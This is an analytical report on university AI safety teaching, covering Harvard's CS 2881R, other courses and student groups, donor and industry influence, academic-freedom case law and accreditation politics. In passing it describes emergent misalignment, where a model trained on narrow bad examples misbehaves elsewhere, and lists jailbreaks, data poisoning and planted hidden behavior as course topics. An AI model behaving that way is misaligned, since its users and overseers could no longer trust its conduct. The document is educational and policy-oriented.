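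Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (July 20, 2025) listed questions the course might cover and said it would probably not reach many of them. Classes began on September 4. The syllabus, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), planned 13 lectures but left the assignments and project to "be determined later," so a curriculum committee could hardly have approved those details in advance.

Harvard listed the course under the general heading "Topics in Foundations of ML." Many departments keep such headings in the catalog so instructors can teach something new without proposing a permanent course.

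Barak capped enrollment to keep discussion manageable and limit computing costs. Applicants had to replicate a version of a result called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled out an interest form and about 70 took the course, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates.

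The course was cheap apart from the staff. Barak reimbursed computing costs of up to $40 for the entry task, about $50 per group for a midterm project and $500 for each final project. The roughly 23 final projects could have cost at most about $11,500, and most students used much less than the limit. The time of a professor and four teaching assistants was the larger expense, and Rinberg admits to having spent a lot of time on the course.

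For the midterm, students recreated one of five safety papers and changed something, such as the model or the dataset, to see whether the result held. Many final projects extended this work, while others were more open-ended. Two groups, for example, looked for ways to identify an unknown model from its answers to a small set of questions. Of the teaching described here, these assignments probably come closest to making students safety-literate, because everyone had to run a test and find out where a published claim failed. But they mostly trained students to recognize and measure failures, and a student could do well without proposing a fix.

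In Harvard's official evaluation (Harvard, 2025), 35 of the 65 enrolled students responded and rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the department. Of the 32 who answered a question about their plans for study or work, 18 said the course had affected those plans "quite a bit" or "very much." Students rated the feedback on their work slightly below the department's average, and several wanted more technical material.

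The course is a poor guide to how a compulsory one would go, because applicants had to compete for places. At least one student already helped run Harvard's AI safety student group. Rinberg thinks the course would have gone less well with undergraduates, because it played down grades and relied on students who wanted to learn. Instructors of a required unit would need clearer instructions and stricter grading guides, and would still have some students who did not want to be there.

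Barak taught the course again in fall 2026, with lectures on AI's hacking abilities, the economics of AI and the possibility that AI will speed up its own development (Barak, 2026). The repeat offering is a good sign for the course's survival, although the same professor still runs it.

### Courses that count toward a degree

Carnegie Mellon's 15-783, Trustworthy AI: Theory and Practice, is closer to an ordinary part of a degree. Tan and colleagues classify it as a graduate course for doctoral breadth, which suggests that PhD students can use it to meet a requirement to study several areas. Students complete assignments and projects on subjects such as models that fail when conditions differ from their training data, models that memorize private information, poisoned training data, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

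Carnegie Mellon also influenced Stanford, where a new class on trustworthy machine learning would build on one that an instructor named Datta had created and taught at Carnegie Mellon (Stanford, 2021). Master's students in computer science could count the Stanford class toward a breadth requirement in computing and society. The University of Massachusetts Amherst has a similar course, COMPSCI 684, previously numbered 690F (UMass, *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, 2026). A change like that often means that a department has turned a trial topic into a regular offering.

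Harvard's seminar counted toward students' degrees even though it was experimental. Students could give more than one reason for enrolling, and 22 ticked "elective" while 14 ticked a concentration or department requirement. Students can meet such a requirement with another course, but the credit gives them a reason to enroll beyond an interest in safety.

### Ready-made courses and student groups

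Professors who want to teach safety can use existing material. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, released Introduction to ML Safety, which includes the lectures, readings and assignments needed for a university course. He had worked on it for eight months and aimed it at people who knew machine learning but were not already worried about human extinction. The course starts with how other industries analyze hazards, then moves to robustness, monitoring and alignment. In the programming assignments, students detect unusual inputs and look for hidden behavior planted in a model.

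The Center for AI Safety's course also ran as an eight-week online program with teaching assistants. *Skill up in ML for AI safety* puts the workload at five hours a week and mentions possible in-person sections at some universities. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry who took the course praised its use of real safety engineering, but doubted that techniques for making image classifiers more reliable would help with much more powerful systems. Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, agreed that the techniques would not transfer directly, but replied that they still offer insight into robustness in general. Ready-made courses save preparation time, but the exchange illustrates that a professor who adopts one still has to update the examples.

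Hendrycks has since written a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which the Center for AI Safety offers free online with a shorter course based on it. AISIG, a student group in Groningen, the Netherlands, had taken more than 40 students through another curriculum, AI Safety Fundamentals, over two years. It switched to the center's new course for 2024–25 because, according to the group's *Courses* page, that course also covers malicious use, accidents and excessive dependence on AI.

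BlueDot Impact runs groups in alignment or governance that anyone can apply to join, with readings, mentors and projects. Tan and colleagues found that the amount of technical practice depends on the track. People can learn a lot this way, but the groups are not part of any degree program.

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, offers a less demanding option. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group that met in small sections in summer 2026 and assigned no work between meetings. Topics ranged from reward misspecification to export controls on computer chips, and the program ended with careers in safety research. A group like this can introduce the subject to people who would never sign up for a graduate seminar, but without assignments it cannot tell whether they could plan a test.

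By mid-2023, about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy paid many of their leaders through a fellowship, under which an undergraduate could earn as much as $80,000 a year. The fellowship also provided $14,500 toward health insurance and covered group expenses of up to $100,000. A grant for a professor to develop a course was typically smaller than one student leader's pay.

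### A seven-week course in Japan

Tan and colleagues built their course because they thought Japanese universities had a gap in technical safety teaching. They compared public course descriptions and found that the Japanese courses leaned toward ethics and AI literacy. The University of Tsukuba, for example, combines AI with ethics and social responsibility through electives in several departments. Courses at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon gave students substantial technical practice, such as attacking a model. The comparison was illustrative, so it doesn't show how rare technical safety teaching is in Japan.

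The course met for three and a half hours every Wednesday morning for seven weeks. It began with the basics of machine learning, since some students had little background, and reached alignment in the third week. Three invited speakers talked about how language models work and how to keep AI agents safe. Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, a midterm presentation for 30% and a final group project for 50%. For the project, each group planned how to evaluate and reduce one risk but did not have to carry out the plan.

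At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. Sixteen of them (84%) were satisfied, which is fewer than half of the class. The same number said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety, while two said they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues had no control group and did not test students before or after the course. They acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply and that they cannot credit the course with any gains.

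The results suggest that a university can teach safety to a mixed class without programming labs or much money. One group's project became a paper at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Some students wanted more technical work, and Tan and colleagues plan to add short demonstrations in which the instructor makes a model fail.

### Donors and employers

Open Philanthropy also gave grants directly to professors to develop new courses. The grants could pay for summer salary, release from other teaching, graduate assistants and guest speakers. According to Open Philanthropy, a mid-career academic could expect about $30,000 to $50,000. It recommended $31,773 for Daniel Brown to develop a course on human-AI alignment at the University of Utah, and $58,141 for Ben Levinstein's course on computation and humanity's future at the University of Illinois. Students in the Utah course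 did short homework assignments and a research project, and took on different roles to analyze papers, according to the university's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*.

Critics worry that such donors decide what students think AI safety is. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the Washington Post that "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argue that the movement distracts from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Edwards, who was sympathetic to the subject and had taught it, complained that much of the discussion happens on online forums that bypass expert review. The founder of Stanford's student group lent the critics some support by writing that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors."

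Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism deserves a strong response but has the same root problem as the theoretical risks, since in both cases AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. He added that the foundation paid for work on the theoretical risks because others were neglecting them, as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus. In a comment on *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, another employee wrote that the foundation hoped today's students would become researchers and advocates for safer systems. This supports the view that the grants were meant to build a movement as well as to teach.

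Open Philanthropy's course grants left professors a lot of freedom. Applicants submitted an outline of about one page and could depart from it as long as they kept to the topic. Open Philanthropy said it would be excited to fund critical perspectives, and it asked for the syllabus and student evaluations only after the course ended.

The donor had more influence over which courses existed. Of the 17 entries on Open Philanthropy's list of past course grantees, eight are about effective altruism (using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible) or longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in our decisions), and only five are clearly about AI. A professor who wanted to teach students to audit hiring software could have applied, but the topic was not on the foundation's list. Donors can therefore shape a curriculum without choosing any of the readings, by paying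 for some professors' time and not others'.

Stanford's course content suggests that the critics' fears were not fully realized there. The course covers the effects of biased or limited data, and its site includes a warning that white men from rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk. Deb Raji, a critic of how computer science departments teach ethics, was a guest on the fall 2025 schedule. In *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, an instructor preparing to teach a safety course for the fourth time recommends presenting sexist and racist algorithms as a current form of misalignment. That is close to Levine's position, though Gebru might reply that it still lets safety researchers define the problem.

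AI companies may have more influence than donors. The published schedule for Harvard's 2025 course names ten guest lecturers, eight from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and two from independent safety research organizations. The schedule may be incomplete, since students also mentioned talks by economists. At Stanford that fall, three of the seven guests came from AI companies. One student complained in Harvard's evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and that posting recordings of nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion.

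Barak disclosed the job at OpenAI in the syllabus and told students they could take concerns to the engineering school's administration. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written during the term, Barak described trying to find a range of speakers but having more success with colleagues from OpenAI. Excluding company researchers would make the course worse, because they know things about the largest models that few academics can find out. A better remedy would be a format like Princeton's, in which two students must criticize every paper. Barak's guests in fall 2026 included two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones.

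### Speed and fragility

Instructors got these courses started quickly by using arrangements that universities already had.

| Route | Example | Why it is quick |
|---|---|---|
| Student-taught class | Berkeley's introductory course | Needs a faculty sponsor, but no faculty time for lectures |
| Credit for a reading group | Berkeley's interpretability group | Uses an existing course number |
| Topics course | Harvard's CS 2881R | Leaves the content to the instructor |
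| Short elective | Tan and colleagues' course | Takes no time from required courses |

Professors' freedom to rewrite their reading lists also let them keep the content current, which is an advantage over any outside standard in a field that changes this fast. A Harvard student praised Barak for choosing papers that had appeared the same week, while CS2023 has no topic on alignment.

Instructors who are free to start a course are also free to drop it, and an elective can disappear when its instructor leaves because no one needs it to graduate. Several students credited one teaching assistant with most of the work on Harvard's course. Open Philanthropy hoped its grantees would teach their courses at least three times but did not require it, and it has closed the program for the foreseeable future. In response to Rinberg's account, one of its grantmakers offered possible help with administrative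 costs to any university that wanted to run its own version of Harvard's seminar. That might spread the course, but the new versions would also start out dependent on a donor.

Capacity also limits enrollment. About a quarter as many people took Harvard's course as had filled out the interest form. Some of the others probably lost interest or never applied, but a seminar with a heavy research component can't expand much without more staff.

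### How embedded ethics grew

Embedded ethics programs also began with a few willing professors, and some have reached far more students. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, started Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program in 2017. The University of Toronto's program began in 2020 as a two-year pilot. According to the university's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations*, it reached 400 computer science students in its first year and exceeded 8,000 enrollments four years later, with another 1,500 in courses outside the department. Some students will be counted more than once in the enrollment figures.

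The Toronto team could expand quickly because it put its modules into courses that students were already taking. Steve Engels, who teaches a fourth-year class on video game design, put a module on addiction next to a lecture on the psychological techniques that make games compelling, and found it felt like a natural extension. The team planned for every computer science undergraduate to have modules in at least one or two courses a year. The computer science department and a research institute also backed the program, so it depended less on any one person than the safety seminars do.

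A similar approach could work for safety. The professor with a two-week unit might reach more students by persuading colleagues to add one session each to their machine learning, software engineering and security courses than by starting an elective. Those colleagues would need suitable material, and Toronto's experience suggests that someone has to help them write it.

Outside money also helped embedded ethics. The Responsible Computing Challenge, which Mozilla and several philanthropic partners launched in 2018 with up to $3.5 million, paid universities to work ethics into undergraduate computing courses. As with Open Philanthropy's grants, the donors chose the subject and professors designed the teaching. The Mozilla Foundation's *Accreditation and Ethics*, part of its teaching guide, points to ABET's ethics outcome, which instructors can cite to persuade a department to keep an ethics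 module after the grant runs out. They have no equally clear rule to cite for a safety module.

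## Who controls a course in law, and how governments have used that power

An instructor who cites ABET's ethics outcome to protect a module is relying on ABET to keep the outcome and on the university to leave the module alone. US courts have usually let public universities overrule professors about what goes into a course. ABET removed diversity from its criteria two weeks after President Trump signed an order against federal diversity programs. Outside control can also add material, and governments elsewhere have required engineering degrees to include ethics.

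### What professors expect of each other

The basic American text on academic freedom is the AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), which the association and a body representing colleges agreed on. Under the statement, teachers have "freedom in the classroom in discussing their subject" but should avoid unrelated controversial matter. In 1970 the two groups explained that they had no wish to discourage controversy and only wanted teachers to avoid "persistently intruding" unrelated material. They also extended the protection to part-time faculty and teaching assistants, which matters for AI safety because junior staff do much of the work in the existing courses.

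By this standard, a machine learning professor can add a lecture on reward misspecification, since how a model learns the wrong goal is part of the subject. A lecture on whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity is more controversial but still related to the course. Spending several classes recruiting students for a political campaign would be harder to defend.

The 1940 statement doesn't settle what happens when a professor refuses to teach something that colleagues have agreed on. According to the AAUP's *Freedom to Teach Statement*, a committee wrote the 2013 text because many people had asked how individual freedom fits with the faculty's collective responsibility for the curriculum, particularly in courses with several sections. The committee concluded that the group's decision may prevail, but the AAUP attached conditions: common syllabi should not come from "departmental or administrative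 fiat," and instructors may tell their students what they think is wrong with the shared textbook.

A professor who was outvoted on the safety unit could therefore explain their objection in class. Students might learn more from that than from an instructor who agreed with all of the material. If the department chair wrote the unit alone and ordered everyone to teach it, the professor would have a fair complaint.

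The AAUP is less firm about outside bodies. In its 1966 statement on governance, it objects to external requirements on course content but concedes that the policies of bodies with jurisdiction over a university may limit how far the university can follow faculty advice. An accreditor seems to be such a body, at least for a university that has asked for its approval.

These norms have legal force only where a university has written them into a contract or handbook. Such written commitments are the main protection at private universities such as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, because the First Amendment restrains only government bodies. The protection can be strong. In 2018 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that Marquette, a private university, had broken its contract by suspending a professor over a blog post protected by the contract's promise of academic freedom.

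### What the courts have decided

Professors at public universities have sometimes argued that the First Amendment lets them choose what to teach. Federal appeals courts have mostly disagreed, but each court's rulings bind only the states it covers, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Phillip Bishop, who taught exercise physiology at the University of Alabama, sometimes mentioned Christian beliefs in class and held an optional session on evidence of God in the human body. The university told Bishop to stop both. A lower court sided with Bishop, but the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia reversed the decision in *Bishop v. Aronov* (1991). The judges reasoned that a classroom is not an open forum during teaching time, and that a university may place reasonable limits on what its employees teach there. They gave weight to academic freedom but found no independent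 constitutional right to it. Under the ruling, if a professor and the university disagreed about course content, the university's judgment would prevail.

*Edwards v. California University of Pennsylvania* (1998) went further. Dilawar Edwards, a tenured professor, had added material on bias, censorship and religion to a course on educational media, and the university wanted him to return to an earlier syllabus. Alito, then an appeals court judge and now on the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. It held that a public university professor has no First Amendment right to decide what will be taught in the classroom, because a university that sets its own curriculum is choosing its own message. The judges therefore did not have to ask, as the court in Bishop's case had, whether the restriction was reasonable. Dorn, in the blog post *Alito and academic freedom*, calls this the "most worrisome" passage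 because it undermines the idea that an individual professor has any academic freedom separate from the institution's.

The same court extended the reasoning to grades in *Brown v. Armenti* (2001), another case from the same university. According to a summary by the University of Alabama in Huntsville, a professor had failed a graduate student who attended three of 15 classes. The university's president ordered the professor to change the F to an incomplete. The professor refused, lost the job and sued. The trial court ruled for the professor, but the appeals court held that grading falls under the university's freedom to decide how a course is taught. An instructor who agreed to teach a required ethics unit but refused to grade it as the department needed for its ABET review would probably lose too.

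Professors have done better in the appeals court that covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. In *Parate v. Isibor* (1989), it ruled that a university could change a student's grade itself but could not force the professor to change it. By analogy, a university might face less legal risk if it gave the safety unit to a colleague than if it made an objecting professor present it.

The same court decided *Meriwether v. Hartop* in 2021. Nicholas Meriwether, a philosophy professor at Shawnee State University in Ohio, would not use a transgender student's pronouns and offered to use only the student's last name. The university gave him a written warning, and he sued. Its lawyers relied on *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their job. The appeals judges held that this rule doesn't apply to professors'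 teaching and scholarship. They weighed Meriwether's interest in speaking on a contested public question against the university's interests and allowed the lawsuit to continue. The university settled in 2022 for $400,000.

This ruling protects professors more than *Edwards* does, but it gives only limited help to someone who refuses to teach a topic. The dispute was about how Meriwether addressed a student, and the judges did not decide who sets a philosophy syllabus. They also ruled at an early stage, when a court assumes the facts are as the person suing describes them. A professor might use the case to resist a script that required endorsing a contested view, such as that governments should slow AI development. It would be much harder to argue that teaching students to test a classifier on unusual inputs expresses a political opinion.

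The table applies the AAUP's standards and these rulings to the professor's two-week unit. The last column is a forecast of how a court would probably decide, since none of the cases was about computing.

| Situation at a public university | AAUP standards | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| A professor adds the unit to an elective they alone teach | The professor decides | The university can probably order it removed |
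| A professor refuses a unit that the teaching group has adopted | The group's decision may prevail after proper discussion | The university can probably insist or reassign the course |
| A professor teaches the unit but criticizes it in class | The professor is free to do so | Unsettled, with better odds in Ohio than in Pennsylvania |
| Administrators impose the unit without consulting the faculty | Breaks the norm | Probably lawful |

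The law therefore gives a department more power to require safety content than most departments use. It also lets the university remove a safety course whose instructor has done nothing wrong.

These cases leave open who speaks for the university. Usually the faculty does, but a governing board or a legislature can claim the same authority. A 2022 Florida law restricted how instructors at public universities could teach several ideas about race and sex. Florida's lawyers argued that a professor's speech in class is the state's own speech, which the state may control. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2022 and blocked the law at public universities, and Florida appealed. If courts accepted the argument, legislatures as well as departments could rely on *Bishop* and *Edwards*.

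### How ABET's diversity wording came and went

An accreditor's ethics rule can also change under political pressure. In ABET's criteria for 2026–27, outcome 4, on professional responsibilities, refers only to "legal and ethical principles". The wording was the same in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2023*, which covered the 2023–24 reviews. At the back of that document, ABET printed a proposal to add diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility to the outcome. ABET never put the proposal into force, though it is easy to mistake for the rule.

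| Date | Diversity wording in ABET's computing criteria |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | ABET proposes that graduates take into account "legal, ethical, diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility principles," and that programs cover inclusive and accessible design |
| November 2023 | Outcome 4 stays as it was. ABET proposes that universities foster a respectful environment, which it defines as one that "is inclusive" |
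| October 2024 | ABET proposes that the curriculum include diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility topics |
| February 2025 | ABET's board votes to remove all such wording and closes the comment period |
| 2025–26 criteria | "Inclusive" disappears from the definition of a respectful environment, and "accessible" from the rule on laboratories and equipment |

State legislatures probably stopped the first proposal. ABET had planned to apply it from the 2024–25 reviews, but in 2023 it announced that it was reexamining this plan because several states had proposed or passed laws against diversity requirements in accreditation. ABET acknowledged that those laws did not directly affect its criteria, but it wanted to avoid conflicting with legislation or putting any university at legal risk. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2024* left outcome 4 unchanged.

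ABET's engineering commission began working on a diversity clause in 2019, published a draft in 2022 and tested it in a voluntary two-year pilot, according to *Civil Engineering Program Implementation of Proposed ABET EAC Criterion 5* (Morse, Saviz and Delatte, 2025). ABET reported that 185 programs at 40 institutions in six countries had volunteered. In October 2024 the engineering delegation gave final approval to a requirement, to take effect in 2025–26, for content that "ensures awareness of diversity, equity, and inclusion."

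On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against diversity programs in the federal government. On February 3, ABET's board met in closed session and voted to remove diversity wording from every set of criteria, end public comment on the pending proposals, and tell the commissions not to apply such criteria in reviews already under way. In a letter the next day, ABET cited the difficulties that universities and industry were facing and said the decision would give it more time to understand their needs. *STEM Accreditor Drops DEIA From Its Standards* (Moody, 2025) quotes a more direct email, which referred to "heightened scrutiny of higher education and accreditation" and to recent directives and legislation.

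The January order covered the government's own programs and did not require ABET to do anything. ABET also doesn't control access to federal student aid, so the government had less direct power over it than over the agencies that accredit whole universities. ABET acted anyway, and in one meeting undid what engineers had spent more than five years preparing. The engineering clause never took effect. Civil engineering lost a rule already in force that required students to apply principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, alongside sustainability, risk and resilience, to engineering problems.

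Faculty opinion seems to have made little difference. The board skipped the public comment period that ABET normally requires for a substantive change. A few months earlier, Morse and colleagues had surveyed about 260 heads of civil engineering programs. Of the 44 who replied, about 80% rated diversity content as having medium or high importance to their program, and 77% reported medium or high support among their faculty. Supporters may have been more likely to reply, and Morse and colleagues note that support might have changed after the order.

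ABET kept most of the ethics content, including the rules on algorithmic fairness and the effects of computing on society, so a class on a hiring model that rejects qualified women would still count. It dropped the proposed requirement for software that serves "diverse user communities," even though much of that was ordinary engineering, such as making a program work for blind users. It also deleted "accessible" from a rule about laboratory equipment, which suggests that it was trying to remove certain words more than to reconsider what programs teach.

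Safety content could be vulnerable in the same way. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the institute continued to test AI models. A criterion requiring graduates to test AI systems for failures would probably attract less political attention than one requiring them to study AI safety, and students could learn the same things under either.

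### Federal pressure on other accreditors

Legal uncertainty led other accreditors to give way too, some of them before any court had decided what the law required. *As Colleges Face Funding Threat, Accreditors Offer Flexibility* (Moody, 2025) reports that in late February 2025 accreditors were relaxing their diversity standards, even though courts had blocked one executive order and a letter from the Education Department was probably unenforceable.

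On April 23, 2025, Trump signed the order *Reforming Accreditation to Strengthen Higher Education*. It told the Secretary of Education to act against accreditors that require unlawful discrimination in the name of diversity, if necessary by suspending or ending their recognition. It also called for accreditors to make universities prioritize "intellectual diversity" among faculty, and for the department to resume recognizing new accreditors. The order singled out the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools.

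The American Bar Association suspended its diversity rule in February 2025. Its council later voted to scrap the rule, though the change might not become formal until 2027, according to *American Bar Association Deals Major Blow to DEI in Sweeping Change* in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet relaying a Reuters report. The accreditor for the western United States considered dropping its diversity language in December 2024 but decided against it. It put the standards on hold in May 2025 and dropped the language in October, after a review and public comment, according to the UCLA Faculty Association (2025), which quotes Inside Higher Ed. The main business school accreditor proposed 2026 standards that would present diversity differently, but insisted that its expectations about inclusive teaching and social impact remained, according to Insight Into Academia's *AACSB Navigates DEI Pressures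 in New Global Accreditation Framework*.

The department's October 2026 rule turned parts of the April order into regulation. Its clause on academic freedom and intellectual diversity could help a professor whose university tried to cancel a course critical of AI companies, but it could equally help one who refused to teach a department's ethics unit, calling it political. The effect will depend on how accreditors interpret the clause.

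Easier recognition for new agencies is likely to benefit an accreditor for public universities that six southern university systems, including those of Florida and Texas, announced in June 2025. An accreditor that answers to the states whose universities it reviews would be less likely to defend faculty against a state government.

### State laws on course content

Texas has gone furthest in moving authority over the curriculum from faculty to governing boards. Under Senate Bill 37, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, faculty senates at public universities can only advise. Each university's board must review the general education curriculum, the courses all undergraduates take, at least every five years. The law also created a state ombudsman to handle complaints that a university has broken such rules.

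Senate Bill 37 has little direct effect on machine learning courses, because they belong to a major. It could affect a university that wanted all its students to take a course on AI and society, since a board would review that course and could decide it wasn't essential. If the board removed a general ethics course that a computer science department relied on to meet ABET's outcome 4, the department would have to teach the subject itself or risk ABET finding that it didn't meet the outcome.

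University boards have written stricter rules of their own. In November 2025 the regents of the Texas A&M University System, who govern several public universities, required a president's approval for courses that advocate "race or gender ideology." They also barred faculty in every subject, including computing, from teaching material inconsistent with the approved syllabus. Under that rule, an instructor who assigned papers that had appeared the same week, as Boaz Barak did at Harvard, would be taking a risk unless the approved syllabus left room for recent research.

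In January 2026 Texas A&M told the philosopher Martin Peterson to remove readings from Plato and modules on race and gender from an introductory ethics course or teach something else. Peterson revised the course. Days after the term began, the university also canceled Leonard Bright's graduate class on ethics and public policy because administrators wanted more detail about when it would discuss race and gender. Neither course was about computing, but Peterson also works on the ethics of engineering and AI. An instructor in Texas planning a class on biased policing software could reasonably wonder whether it needed the university president's approval, and might choose a less risky topic.

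### Governments that order ethics in

States can also require subjects. Texas has long made undergraduates at its public universities take six credit hours of American history and six of government. These requirements apply to students in every department, including departments that choose not to seek ABET accreditation. If Texas required a course on AI risks in the same way, the course would reach more students than any accreditor's rule.

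So far, American states have mostly focused on schools. Muzny and colleagues report that states are writing and implementing policies to add AI literacy to primary and secondary education. New Jersey's 2026 bill on model AI curricula would reach public colleges, but its control would be mild because faculty could adapt or ignore a model curriculum, unless the legislature later tied funding to its use. A model unit on testing AI systems, free to every public college, would also help instructors who don't know how to teach the subject.

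China's government directly orders universities to teach ethics. In 2018 engineering ethics became a compulsory course in the country's professional master's degrees in engineering. In a 2020 guideline, the Ministry of Education told universities to strengthen ethics education in engineering courses, a category that includes the AI major. In 2022 the Communist Party and the government called for the ethics of science and technology to become an important part of undergraduate and graduate education in relevant fields. A Chinese ministry can therefore make decisions that ABET has left to each department.

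The main purpose of the 2020 guideline is to build political education into every university course. Under it, engineering instructors are supposed to inspire students to serve the country through technology, and ethics is part of the same instruction. A student might learn a good deal about an engineer's duty to the public, but an instructor would take a risk by asking whether the police should use facial recognition at all.

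### Outside control as a route or a threat

The argument for outside control is that an accreditor or a state can require safety teaching for students whose professors would never volunteer it. Courts are unlikely to stop a public university from complying, and *Edwards* gives an objecting professor almost no legal basis for a challenge. States could also impose the requirement on prestigious public departments that don't seek ABET accreditation.

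People who fear outside control can point out that each of these advantages also helps anyone who wants to remove the subject. ABET's board deleted its diversity wording in one meeting. The courts' deference to universities would protect a governing board that canceled a safety course as much as a department that required one. Officials would also decide what counts as safety. One government might want students to learn how to keep chatbots from criticizing it, and another might consider any discussion of catastrophic risk an attack on its AI industry. A syllabus that needs official approval would go out of date quickly, because the field's failures change from year to year.

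The disagreement depends partly on who the outsiders are. ABET's computing criteria come from a society of computing professionals, who publish drafts and leave the teaching to each department. A legislature doesn't customarily do either, though voters can remove its members. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because ABET changed its wording under pressure from governments. If an accreditor required safety teaching, the requirement would last only as long as the accreditor was willing to defend it.

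How much a requirement specifies also matters. A rule that graduates must be able to plan a test for an AI system's failures would let professors choose the systems, the failures and the readings. It would be hard to turn into political instruction, and if a university lost the rule, its instructors would still know how to teach the skill. A rule that prescribed a list of approved risks would be easier to enforce but also easier to abuse.

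A requirement that a department adopts by its own vote is the most secure, because the courts and the AAUP would probably respect it and changes to ABET's wording would not affect it. A hostile governing board could still overrule the department, and in a state such as Texas the faculty would have little formal power to resist.
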